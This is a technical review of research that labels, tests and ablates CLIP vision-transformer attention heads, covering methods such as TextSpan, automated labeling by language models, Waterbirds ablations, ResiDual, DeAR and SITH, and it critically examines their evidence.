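L21H4's descriptions are about dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and ancient castle walls. L22H9's are about food, soap bubbles, a music performance, hands in an embrace and a technology display. L23H15's list starts with "Resonant harmony" and "Subtle nuance", neither of which names anything one could point to in a picture.

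Gandelsman and colleagues consider three explanations for such lists. Some heads may not correspond to any coherent property. A head may track a property that no sentence in the pool describes. Or some heads may have a coherent role only when their outputs are considered together, so the list for a single head would show only part of it.

The lists don't show which explanation applies, but a few contain hints. L20H13 has both "Image taken from a distance" and "A close-up shot", which are opposite ends of one scale. Its other three descriptions are about a photographic toning style, Beijing and a novelist. This may be a head for camera distance with too few suitable sentences in the pool, or the pairing may be a coincidence. An easy test would be to add twenty sentences about camera distance and run TextSpan again.

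Some descriptions may also reflect the images more than the head. "An image with dogs" is among the top five for six different heads, including L21H4. If the head outputs came from ImageNet images, where more than 100 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, the difference between dogs and everything else would account for a lot of variation in any head that is at all sensitive to it. On a collection with few dogs, L21H4's list would probably start with something else.

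If a head mixes several properties, studying smaller units might separate them. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) tried this in CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network with an attention layer at its end. It split the output into contributions from pairs of one neuron and one head. Judging by the images they retrieved, some pairs seemed less mixed than others, but some still combined unrelated concepts. This is only indirect evidence about ViT-L/14, which has a different architecture, but it fits the first explanation, that some units may have no single role, better than the other two.

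### Labels written by ChatGPT

Labeling heads by hand is slow and must be repeated for each new model. In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) automated the labeling for six CLIP models, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP. They ran TextSpan on every head in the last four layers of each model and labeled five heads themselves. They then gave ChatGPT those five examples in a prompt and had it label the remaining heads from their TextSpan descriptions. The last four layers contain 48 heads in each ViT-B model, which has 12 heads per layer, and 64 in each ViT-L/14 model, for a total of 320 across the six models.

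Madasu and colleagues used the labels to measure how easy a model is to interpret. Their association score is the share of heads for which at least three of the five descriptions match the label. Let $H$ be the number of heads and let $m_{h,i}$ be 1 if description $i$ of head $h$ matches that head's label and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\sum_{i=1}^{5} m_{h,i} \ge 3\right]$$

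where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers judged the matches by hand.

The entanglement score is meant to capture how often heads have the same label, and lower is better. Madasu and colleagues define it only in words, as the mean frequency at which heads exhibit the same label, and add that a score of zero means that all heads are disentangled from each other. If $p_h$ is the label of head $h$, one formula that fits is the share of heads whose label also belongs to another head:

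$$E = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\,p_h = p_{h'} \text{ for some } h' \neq h\,\right]$$

Another is $E' = 1 - D/H$, where $D$ is the number of different labels. For four heads labeled color, color, color and animals, the first formula gives 3/4 and the second 1/2. We can't tell from the published scores which one Madasu and colleagues used, because all six are whole numbers of heads divided by 48 or 64, apart from cut-off decimals, and both formulas produce such values. The table shows the scores with the corresponding number of heads in brackets.

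| Model | Training data | Heads | Entanglement | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI | 48 | 0.437 (21) | 0.437 (21) |
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp | 48 | 0.52 (25) | 0.145 (7) |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI | 48 | 0.5 (24) | 0.354 (17) |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 48 | 0.541 (26) | 0.166 (8) |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 64 | 0.359 (23) | 0.453 (29) |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 64 | 0.343 (22) | 0.562 (36) |

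The last row is the model from the 64-head catalogue. 36 of its heads have a consistent theme by this looser standard of three matches out of five.

### Are larger models easier to interpret?

Madasu and colleagues conclude that they are, since both ViT-L/14 models have lower entanglement and higher association than all four ViT-B models. The paper's text partly contradicts this by describing OpenAI's larger model as more entangled than the smaller ones. However, the published entanglement scores are 0.359 for the larger model and 0.437 and 0.5 for the smaller ones, which supports the overall conclusion.

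The strength of the support depends on the training data. Between the two LAION-2B models, association rises from 8 of 48 heads to 36 of 64, which is hard to dismiss as noise. Between OpenAI's ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, it rises only from 0.437 to 0.453. Changing the judgment on one head in the smaller model would move its score by 0.021, more than the 0.016 difference between the two models.

The comparison also covers different proportions of the networks, since four layers are the last third of a 12-layer ViT-B but only the last sixth of a 24-layer ViT-L. In the ViT-L/14 catalogue, the earliest of the four layers has the fewest clear roles. If roles generally become clearer toward the end of a network, the ViT-B models would score lower simply because the analysis starts relatively earlier in them. Comparing the last two layers of ViT-B with the last four of ViT-L would remove this difference.

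Entanglement is a doubtful measure of interpretability. Four heads that all track geographic location would raise the score, even though each has a clear role. A model full of incoherent heads could score zero if ChatGPT gave each one a different label. Under either formula, a score of 22/64 means that the catalogue model received at least 42 different labels, which is surprisingly many given how often colors, places, people and animals recur in it. Some labels may be near-synonyms counted as different, and others may be one-off names for mixed lists. Both would lower the score without making any head easier to understand.

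### What a label based on text can miss

ChatGPT received the descriptions but not the images or the head's output, so any error in TextSpan's list carries over to the label. A language model also tends to produce a label whether or not the list supports one. *Pruning the Paradox*, a later study with several of the same researchers, includes a head, L21H6, labeled "Professions". The head's descriptions are about Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion, an animal trainer and a leg, and only the animal trainer is a profession. The association score would count this head as a failure, which someone using only the label would not know.

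The association score comes from a judge checking whether five sentences fit the label that ChatGPT chose for them. A high score shows that the sentences have something in common. It doesn't show that the label is true of the head, because the check doesn't use the head's behavior on images.

*Pruning the Paradox* replaced the human judges with three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet) and counted a description as a match only if all three agreed. On 100 descriptions from three CLIP models, their verdicts agreed closely with those of one human rater. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.81 and 0.83. This is good evidence that language models can do the matching as a person would, though the only rater was one of the study's authors. Like the models, the rater compared sentences with labels, so the agreement doesn't show whether the sentences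 describe the head.

Using only the top five descriptions is a further weakness. In one figure, Gandelsman and colleagues printed ten descriptions for each of three randomly chosen heads. One of these heads has the list that the appendix assigns to L21H0. Its first five descriptions are all about color or tone, so a label based on them would be "color" without exceptions. The next five are about Laos, a lakeside retreat, African motifs, a blue color palette and the Galápagos Islands, and four of these don't mention color.

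This doesn't prove that the head responds to Laos. The sixth pick can't be taken as literally as the first, and what is left of the vector for "Picture taken in Laos" by then may well reflect the greens and browns of typical photos from there. But if the later descriptions are too unreliable to count against a label, they are also too unreliable to support one. The label then rests on the first few directions, which cover only part of the head's output.

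### Evidence from images

Madasu and colleagues built CLIP-InterpreT, a tool for checking head labels against pictures with heatmaps and image retrieval. The user uploads an image and chooses one of the six models. The tool can then show which parts of the image contribute to a head's match with a text, or contrast the heatmaps for two texts. It can also find images similar to the uploaded one according to a single head or all heads with the same label, and images that match a text according to one head.

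The heatmaps for L22H13 are among the more convincing examples. Madasu and colleagues show that the head's heatmap highlights the Eiffel Tower for a text about Paris, the Statue of Liberty for New York, Christ the Redeemer for Brazil and the Taj Mahal for India. The texts name only the places, so the head's contribution must connect each landmark with its location.

But a landmark is usually the most prominent object in a photo of it, and a head that highlighted prominent objects could produce similar maps. CLIP as a whole also highlights the regions that match a text, so a good map from one head doesn't show that the head is special. To show that, one would need to see a color head fail to produce a good map for the same image and text. As a partial control, Gandelsman and colleagues compare two maps for each head and image, one for the description with the largest coefficient in the head's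 output and one for the description with the most negative. This shows that a head's map depends on the text, but it doesn't compare heads with each other.

Retrieval with a single head makes that comparison possible and needs no text at all. Given an image $I$, Gandelsman and colleagues rank every other image $I'$ by the dot product of the head's contributions to the two:

$$s(I, I') = \langle c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I),\; c_{\text{head}}^{l,h}(I') \rangle$$

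For the same starting image, a color head returned pictures of black-and-white objects and a counting head returned pictures with two objects, so the difference must come from the heads. Because the image ranking doesn't use the sentence pool, it is more independent evidence for the labels than another look at the descriptions. It also supports "counting" over "written numbers" as the second head's role, at least for that image. Madasu and colleagues report a similar contrast in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, where a photo of pandas retrieved images with similar colors through L11H7 and images of animals through L10H5.

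The score has a flaw that could blur such results. Write the head's contribution to $I$ as its average over all images plus a difference, $c(I) = c_{\text{avg}} + d(I)$. The score then becomes

$$s(I, I') = \langle c_{\text{avg}},\, c(I') \rangle + \langle d(I),\, c(I') \rangle$$

The first term is the same for every query image, so it favors certain images in every search. TextSpan ignores the average, so retrieval and description measure slightly different things. Subtracting the average from both contributions before taking the dot product would make them consistent.

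A larger problem is that people judge the retrieved images while knowing the label. In one CLIP-InterpreT example, a search using the heads labeled "pattern" and a picture of an animal lying on grass returned more animals lying on grass. Madasu and colleagues describe this as a shared pattern, but in the catalogue, pattern means stripes and polka dots. Someone who hadn't seen the label would more likely have said "animals" or "outdoors". Neither paper reports a score for its retrieval results. A blind test would be more informative. Raters would see only the retrieved images and name what they have in common, and the researchers would compare their answers with the labels and with answers for randomly chosen heads.

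The evidence for heads that respond to text in images goes beyond lists and selected examples. Such text easily misleads CLIP, which can classify a picture of a cat as a goose if the word "Goose" is written across it. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) reports that a score that needs no concept labels separates lexical heads, which process written words, from semantic heads, which process the scene. Shifting the lexical heads' attention away from patches with text suppressed the effect of the words while preserving CLIP's recognition of the scene. This fits the "letters" label of L22H8 but also suggests that the label may be too narrow, since a head that helps CLIP read "Goose" must contribute more than the presence of single letters.

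## What happens when labeled CLIP heads are removed or used alone?

Removing a head tests whether its label is right. If a head is correctly labeled "location", CLIP should do worse without it at judging where a photo was taken but about as well at other tasks. A drop in accuracy on one task isn't enough to confirm the label, because removing an important head with the wrong label would also lower accuracy. Comparing the effects across tasks, or between heads with different labels, is a better test.

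### Location heads and the Waterbirds test

The Waterbirds dataset combines photos of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land. A model that relies on the background tends to misclassify waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Average accuracy can hide these errors, so researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

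In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues used this dataset to test the labels they had given heads by hand, based on TextSpan descriptions, in three OpenCLIP models. They replaced the direct contribution of every head labeled as geographic location or type of place with its average. As a control, they did the same for 10 random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
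|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Best of five random removals | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Without location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

The gain is 25.2 points in ViT-L, 11.9 in ViT-B and 6.1 in ViT-H. Despite these differences, the results for all four groups suggest that the labels worked well in more than one model. The last row below, calculated from the published figures, is each type of bird's accuracy on its usual background minus its accuracy on the other background, averaged over the two types.

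| Accuracy before → after removal (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
| Landbirds on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbirds on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |
| Average effect of the background (points) | 37 → 18 | 37 → 18 | 29 → 15 |

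Removing the location heads cut the background's effect by about half in all three models. ViT-H's worst-group accuracy still rose little because the model also tends to label birds as landbirds. It recognized only 69.8% of waterbirds even on water, and removing the heads strengthened this tendency. Worst-group accuracy reflects both this tendency and the background's effect, so it understates how much the removal reduced the background's effect in ViT-H.

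The results across groups support the location label. In every model, accuracy improved for both groups with mismatched backgrounds, and overall accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points. If the heads had merely been generally important, removing them should have lowered accuracy in most groups.

The random control is harder to interpret. Removing 10 random heads raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy by up to 10 points in the best of five attempts, but some of those heads may have been location heads. At least ten of the 64 heads in the last four layers have descriptions that are mostly about locations or types of place. If the random heads were drawn from those layers, each set of 10 would have included one or two of these on average. Any removal that shifts CLIP slightly toward "landbird" also helps it classify landbirds on water, whether or not it removes information about the background. A gain of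 a few points in worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a head's label is correct.

A stricter control would remove heads with a different label. Color heads would be a good choice, since water is often blue and land is often green or brown. Removing the two kinds of location head separately would also help. Heads for types of place should matter more than heads for countries, because the task is to tell a lake from a forest.

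Gandelsman and colleagues removed only the location heads' direct contributions. The remaining half of the background effect could have come from these heads' influence on later layers, from MLPs or from other heads, so it doesn't show that the researchers missed some location heads.

### Choosing heads without a property label

*Discovering Attention Head Interactions in Vision Transformers* (2026) sorts heads by how they relate to a task and to one another. It also gives each head an "expert coefficient" for a dataset, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST. There are four types of relation:

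- Expert heads respond strongly to a small region that matters for the task.
- Collaborative heads cover different parts of the same object, such as a dog's ears and its eyes.
- Redundant heads attend to similar regions, so removing them barely changes the attention map.
- Interfering heads attend to trees, grass and other background.

In an OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, removing the interfering heads raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.04% to 60.12%, and average accuracy from 76.60% to 83.32%. Five random removals gave a mean worst-group accuracy of 49.90%, with a standard deviation of 2.47 points. This mean is a fairer control than the best result, which Gandelsman and colleagues report as 52.3% for ViT-B. The random removals also help explain that figure, because the best of five draws from such a distribution would typically be about 53%.

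The 13.1-point gain is similar to the 11.9-point gain from removing location heads in the same architecture, so finding heads whose removal helps on Waterbirds doesn't require a location label. It would be useful to know how much the two sets of heads overlap, because a large overlap would support the location label. A small overlap would suggest that background information also reaches the image vector through heads with other labels.

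*CIGMA* (Maliha and Hougen, 2026) measures how much each head relies on the foreground and the background. It masks one or the other and compares the model's predictions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. It then sets the output of the highest-ranked "spurious heads" to zero. Such a ranking can identify heads worth removing, but it doesn't show whether they represent places, colors or something else.

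### Removing heads with consistent descriptions

*Pruning the Paradox* (2025) tests whether heads with coherent descriptions matter more than others. It gives each head a concept consistency score from 0 to 5, which is the number of the head's TextSpan descriptions that all three language-model judges matched to its ChatGPT label. Heads with a score of 5 are "high" and those with 0 or 1 are "low". To remove a head, the study sets the head's attention weights to zero while the model runs. Unlike in the Waterbirds test, this changes the vectors that later layers receive and removes the part of the head's output that is the same for every image.

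The table shows the loss in zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of everyday objects and animals) and Food-101 (101 dishes). The head counts come from the study's lists.

| Model | High / low heads | CIFAR-10 loss, high / low (points) | Food-101 loss, high / low (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 8 / 4 | 4.4 / 2.1 | 10.6 / 1.9 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 11 / 8 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 3.5 / 0.9 |
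| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 / 4 | 14.2 / 1.7 | 12.4 / 1.4 |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 13 / 6 | 3.9 / 7.4 | 19.1 / 5.2 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 / 11 | 0.7 / 1.0 | 2.3 / 0.3 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 21 / 3 | 1.8 / 0.1 | 4.6 / 0.7 |

On Food-101, removing the high-scoring heads always lowered accuracy more than removing the low-scoring ones. But the comparison is uneven because it also meant removing more heads, 21 against 3 in one model. The CIFAR-10 results don't show the consistent difference that the study claims. In the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16, removing six low-scoring heads lowered accuracy nearly twice as much as removing thirteen high-scoring ones.

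The study also removed an equal number of random heads from outside the high-scoring group, averaging over five draws. This did less damage than removing the high-scoring heads, although the difference was smaller in the larger models. This is better evidence that heads with coherent descriptions matter more than others, but the heads' positions could explain part of the difference. In the LAION-2B ViT-B/16, six of the thirteen high-scoring heads are in the final layer, which has only a quarter of the heads that the study scored. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the high-scoring ones would control for this.

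Even with that control, the comparison would say little about whether the labels are correct, because the score only compares sentences with labels.

In a separate, more direct test of the labels, the researchers removed only the location heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Accuracy on Country-211, where the task is to name the country in which a photo was taken, fell from 22.81% to 14.09%. Only one of the model's ten high-scoring heads, L11H6, is labeled "Locations". Removing all ten lowered accuracy to 10.72%, so a single head seems to account for nearly three quarters of the loss. The researchers report that removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect. This is probably the strongest support for a specific label from any CLIP removal experiment so far.

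The result for object heads is weaker. In a ViT-B/32, removing them lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.6% to 86.02%, compared with 87.02% after removing location heads and 87.22% after removing color heads. The differences are small, and both ViT-B/32 models have more high-scoring object heads than location or color heads. The starting accuracy also doesn't match the study's main results, where the two ViT-B/32 models score 75.68% and 72.07% on CIFAR-10.

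### Does removing these heads reduce bias?

*Pruning the Paradox* also concludes that the high-scoring heads are the main contributors to social bias in CLIP. It ranked photos of faces by how well they matched prompts such as "A photo of biologist" for 104 occupations. It then measured bias with MaxSkew, which is higher when the most favored group is more overrepresented among the top-ranked images.

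On FairFace, a dataset of faces labeled by race and gender, removing the high-scoring heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered MaxSkew from 64.61 to 55.55 for race and from 40.19 to 38.21 for gender. In other models the change was often tiny. For example, the gender score for OpenAI's ViT-B/32 fell from 41.24 to 41.11. Race bias in OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rose slightly, from 59.28 to 59.75, although the study describes the reduction as consistent across all models. On a second dataset, SocialCounterfactuals, gender bias in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 rose from 0.81 to 2.03.

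Bias may also have fallen simply because removing heads damaged the model. A damaged model ranks images more randomly, and a random selection from a balanced set of faces has little skew. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 had the largest drop in race bias on FairFace, and it also lost 14 points on CIFAR-10. The bias tables compare the original model only with the version lacking high-scoring heads. Without a comparison that removes random heads and lowers accuracy by the same amount, one can't tell whether the high-scoring heads contain stereotypes or whether CLIP became worse at matching images with occupations.

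### Using a few heads alone

Researchers can also use a head's output without the rest of the image vector, as Gandelsman and colleagues did in their image searches by color and object count. They report similar searches by location and texture. Such a search can show that a head's output contains information about a property, but not that CLIP needs the head, because other heads may make it unnecessary for classification.

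Basile and colleagues measured how well CLIP classifies images with only a small group of heads. They set everything in the final sum to zero except the top 5% of heads, about 19 of the 384 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. They ranked the heads in three ways:

- by how well a head's output correlates with the full image vector
- by the same correlation, using only the directions spanned by the class names
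- by the head's own accuracy on labeled images

| Zero-shot accuracy, OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Average of 10 datasets | MNIST | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| All heads, no MLPs | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Random 5% of heads | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Top 5% by correlation | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Top 5% by accuracy | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

On average, about 19 well-chosen heads did as well as the full model. They did far better than the full model on MNIST, presumably because the other heads added information unrelated to digits, but slightly worse on SUN397, a dataset of varied scenes.

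These rankings don't use text labels, so the result shows that a small group of heads can be enough for a task, but not that their labels are right. Another analysis in the same paper comes closer to testing the labels by comparing the main directions of each head's output on ImageNet with those on 13 other datasets. L23H10, the "counting" head, stood out on both MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. L22H11, whose descriptions mostly concern grays, behaved very differently on grayscale drawings than on ImageNet.

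Both findings fit the descriptions. The first also suggests that "numbers" is a better label than "counting" for L23H10, since the head evidently responds to written digits too. However, the researchers picked these heads after seeing which ones stood out. Predicting them from their labels beforehand would have been a stronger test.

### Reweighting directions within heads

A head can contain both useful and irrelevant information, so keeping or removing it whole is a crude choice. Basile and colleagues developed a finer method called ResiDual. They first find the principal components of each head's and each MLP's output on ImageNet. For an output $X$ with mean $\mu$ and components $\Phi$, they then compute

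$$\mathrm{RD}(X, \lambda) = \Phi^{-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(X - \mu)^T$$

The method subtracts the mean from each output, expresses the remainder in principal components, multiplies each component by its own weight from $\lambda$ and converts the result back. The sum of the adjusted outputs becomes the new image vector. Only the weights $\lambda$ are trained, using labeled images from the target task, so the method isn't zero-shot in the usual sense.

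| Method, OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | Trained numbers | Average of 10 datasets | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Learned linear map of the image vector | 590,000 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| ResiDual, heads and MLPs | 43,000 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| ResiDual, heads only, fewer components | 13,200 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| The same reweighting, applied only to the image vector | 768 | 0.84 | 0.64 |

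The SVHN results show why separating the heads can help. Suppose one head adds a number $s$ along some direction to indicate the digit, and another head adds an unrelated number $n$ along the same direction. The final image vector contains only $s + n$, and no rescaling of that sum recovers $s$. ResiDual can set the second head's weight to zero before adding the two. A linear map can use other directions of the image vector, but it also receives only the sum along this one. In this model, the linear map reached 0.75, 11 points below ResiDual.

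So different heads hold information that the final vector mixes together, as expected if heads specialize. But the weights would work just as well if the components had no meaning that a person could name. Testing the labels would require checking whether the components with the largest weights for SVHN come from heads labeled as number heads. The method also assumes that some component already contains the useful information, and Basile and colleagues expect performance to drop significantly when none does.

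### Adapting CLIP by head role

*DeAR* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the roles of CLIP's heads to determine which parts of the model new training can affect. It builds on prompt learning, which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a few trainable vectors to the token sequence. These vectors can improve accuracy on the training classes but make CLIP worse at recognizing other classes, because the original tokens exchange information with them through every head.

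To assign roles in the last four layers of a ViT-B/16, Ma and colleagues ran TextSpan and grouped the resulting phrases by meaning with an automatic clustering method. This produced 12 groups, of which they chose five for the new tokens: color, shape, texture, object and location. They then measured how widely each head's phrases are spread over the groups. If $P(c_j)$ is the share of a head's phrases closest to group $c_j$, the head's concept entropy is

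$$H = -\sum_j P(c_j) \log_2 P(c_j)$$

A head has an entropy of 0 if all its phrases are about color, and 1 if half are about color and half about shape. Low-entropy heads are called "attribute heads", high-entropy heads "generalization heads", and those in between "mixed heads".

DeAR adds one trainable token for each of the five attributes, starting at the ninth layer. A mask stops the original and new tokens from attending to each other in the generalization heads and in specialized heads outside the five attributes, such as those for numbers or text. Ma and colleagues report that DeAR balances adaptation and generalization well on fifteen datasets and sets a new best result on a benchmark with classes absent from training.

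DeAR's attribute labels partly agree with those from other studies. DeAR counts layers from one, so its object, color and location heads in layer 12 are L11H7, L11H10 and L11H0 counting from zero. *Pruning the Paradox* gives these heads the same three labels in the LAION-2B version of ViT-B/16, but it labels L11H7 "Colors" in OpenAI's version. A mask made for one set of weights could therefore block the wrong heads in another model of the same size. Three of the six phrases printed for DeAR's shape head are about patterns ("A wavy pattern", "Herringbone pattern" and "A polka dot"), so the head's role is less clear than its label suggests.

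The evidence for the "generalization" role is weaker. High entropy means only that a head's descriptions are varied. The head might serve many purposes, have a role missing from TextSpan's pool, or have no clear role at all. In *Pruning the Paradox*, removing the high-scoring heads from OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photos, from 49.85% to 25.49%. Removing the low-scoring heads lowered it only to 47.27%. The first test removed ten heads and the second four, but the gap in accuracy is large. This suggests that CLIP's ability to handle unfamiliar images depends heavily on heads with one clear theme, which DeAR would class as specialized rather than generalizing.

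DeAR could still work because shielding any large group of heads from the new tokens limits how much training can change CLIP, whatever those heads do. Comparing DeAR's mask with one that blocks the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer would show how much the roles contribute.

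## Can a head be labeled from its weights alone?

A TextSpan label depends on which images are used, and it describes the head as a whole. A label such as "colors" doesn't show whether one part of the head handles red and another green.

*From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). SITH splits a head's weights into separate directions and describes each in words, without using the head's output on any image.

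### Splitting a head into directions

SITH starts from $W_{VO}$, the matrix that combines a head's value and output matrices. Because a head in ViT-L/14 has only 64 dimensions, singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into simple parts, gives a sum of 64 terms:

$$W_{VO} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, v_i u_i^{\top}$$

Each $u_i$ is a reading direction, each $v_i$ is the matching writing direction, and both have length one. The singular value $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the connection between them, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. If $a_j$ is the attention from the class token to position $j$ and $x_j$ is the vector there, the head's output at the class token is

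$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i \Big( \sum_j a_j \langle u_i, x_j \rangle \Big)\, v_i$$

Suppose a patch gets half the attention, its dot product with $u_1$ is 3, and $\sigma_1$ is 2. The patch then adds $3v_1$ to the class token, since 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 3.

Gentile and colleagues analyzed the 64 heads in the last four layers of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14, the same heads that Gandelsman and colleagues had described with TextSpan. These heads have 4,096 pairs of directions in total. Gentile and colleagues focused on the writing directions, which feed directly into the final image vector.

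To compare a writing direction with text, the method passes the direction through CLIP's final layer normalization and projection matrix. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so the method also subtracts the average image vector from each direction and the average text vector from each text vector. The average image vector comes from CC12M, a dataset of captioned web images, so the researchers' term for the method, "data-free", is slightly too strong, although this average is the same for every head.

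### From directions to concepts

The simplest way to name a direction is to list the closest texts from a pool of candidates, but this can miss part of the meaning. If a direction represents "a red apple" and the pool has no such phrase, the closest texts may all be about apples, with no mention of red.

SITH instead uses an algorithm called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), which rebuilds the direction as a weighted sum of a few texts. It starts with the text closest to the direction, finds the best coefficient for it and subtracts the result. What remains is the residual $r$. In each later round, COMP gives every unused text $\gamma$ the score

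$$\mathrm{score}(\gamma) = \langle r, \gamma \rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \langle \gamma, s \rangle$$

where $S$ is the set of texts chosen so far. The first term rewards texts that explain what remains of the direction. The second rewards texts similar to those already on the list, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After each choice, COMP refits all the coefficients, none of which may be negative, and updates the residual.

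For example, let the "red apple" direction be (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Text | Vector | Similarity to the direction | Second-round score, λ = 0 | Second-round score, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | already chosen | already chosen |
| orchard | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.24 |
| red | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The two closest texts are "apple" and "orchard". COMP picks "apple" first, which leaves a residual of (0, 0.6, 0), and then picks "red". With λ above 0.75, it would pick "orchard" second instead, making the list more coherent but less accurate. Gentile and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.3 and five texts per direction.

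COMP favors texts similar to those it has already picked, whereas TextSpan puts them at a disadvantage. A list from COMP will therefore tend to look more uniform than one from TextSpan, even if both lists describe the same thing.

The lists also describe only one end of each axis. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the decomposition's choice of end is arbitrary. COMP describes only that end because its coefficients can't be negative. An image whose vectors point away from $u_i$ moves the class token toward the undescribed end.

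### How good are the descriptions?

Gentile and colleagues scored the lists for fidelity and interpretability. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from the chosen texts. For interpretability, GPT-5-mini rated each list from 1 (unrelated concepts) to 5 (one clear theme).

COMP was compared with two simpler methods, using lists of 5 to 50 texts. Taking the closest texts gave coherent lists but poor reconstructions, which barely improved as the lists grew. Matching pursuit without the coherence term gave the best reconstructions but mixed more themes. COMP fell between them and offered the best compromise between coherence and reconstruction in all four layers, scoring better on both toward the end of the network.

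The interpretability score is not fully independent of the method, because COMP selects for coherence and the judge then gives coherent lists higher scores. Coherent lists are also easy to find because COMP searches ConceptNet 5.5, a multilingual collection of 1.35 million words and phrases, while TextSpan's pool has 3,498 entries. Running COMP on random directions within a head's output space would show how much of the coherence comes from the search itself.

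The reconstructions have modest fidelity. The average cosine similarities over the four layers plotted in *From Weights to Concepts* stay below 0.7 even with 50 texts, and a similarity of 0.7 would leave about half of a direction's squared length unexplained. Part of the loss comes from converting the reconstruction back from the shared space for the comparison. Gentile and colleagues suggest that some directions also contain information that doesn't correspond to any concept a person would recognize.

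Even so, replacing the last layer's writing directions with their reconstructions hardly changed zero-shot accuracy on four datasets. The parts of that layer not captured by the texts therefore seem to matter little for classification, although the other 23 layers were left intact.

In another test, the researchers searched CC12M for the images that best matched each direction and asked a model to rate how well they fit the description. SITH scored higher than TextSpan, even when TextSpan used the ConceptNet pool. But the rating instructions were lenient. The researchers told the model to accept symbolic connections and "be imaginative", and they allowed the top score even if only two of four images shared a listed concept. The search also used the whole class-token vector at that layer, so it can show what a direction means, but not that the head added that information.

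### Several concepts inside one head

The examples mostly agree with TextSpan's roles for the same heads.

| Head | Writing direction | Some of COMP's texts | Theme according to TextSpan |
|---|---|---|---|
| L23H8 | First | "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" | Color |
| L21H11 | Fourth | "ocean beach", "surf culture", "southern california" | Geographic location |
| L20H4 | First | "two girls", "two combatants", "comedy duos" | Number |

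TextSpan correctly labeled L23H8 "color", and the weights give a finer breakdown. The head's five strongest writing directions correspond to red, purple, blue, orange and a mixture of yellow and blue.

The directions don't always separate concepts neatly. In L23H0, a head for materials, two of the five strongest directions are about leather, and another combines steel with drinks. Singular value decomposition makes the directions perpendicular, but a model need not store its concepts in perpendicular directions. If two singular values are equal, the decomposition doesn't determine the two directions, since any rotation of the pair fits the matrix equally well.

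The results also help resolve two of the labeling conflicts in earlier work. SITH finds people in L23H4 and letters in L23H11, so *Pruning the Paradox* probably gives the wrong number for its "People" head. The main directions of L22H3 are about clothing, tables and body parts, which supports "object head" over "location head".

This agreement is useful because SITH doesn't use the ImageNet images or the short sentence pool behind the TextSpan labels. But both methods use CLIP's text encoder and final projection, so an error in how those represent a concept would affect both. Gentile and colleagues also compared the roles by inspection and didn't report how many of the 64 heads match.

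The reading directions are more puzzling because they can differ from the writing directions. In L23H8, a color head, the third pair reads yellow and writes blue. In L22H2, a head for places, the first pair reads "house rooms" and writes "outdoor locations". Taken literally, this pair means that a picture of a bedroom would push the image vector toward the outdoors. Gentile and colleagues present such pairs as evidence of alignment, because both directions belong to the same theme, but they don't explain why they differ.

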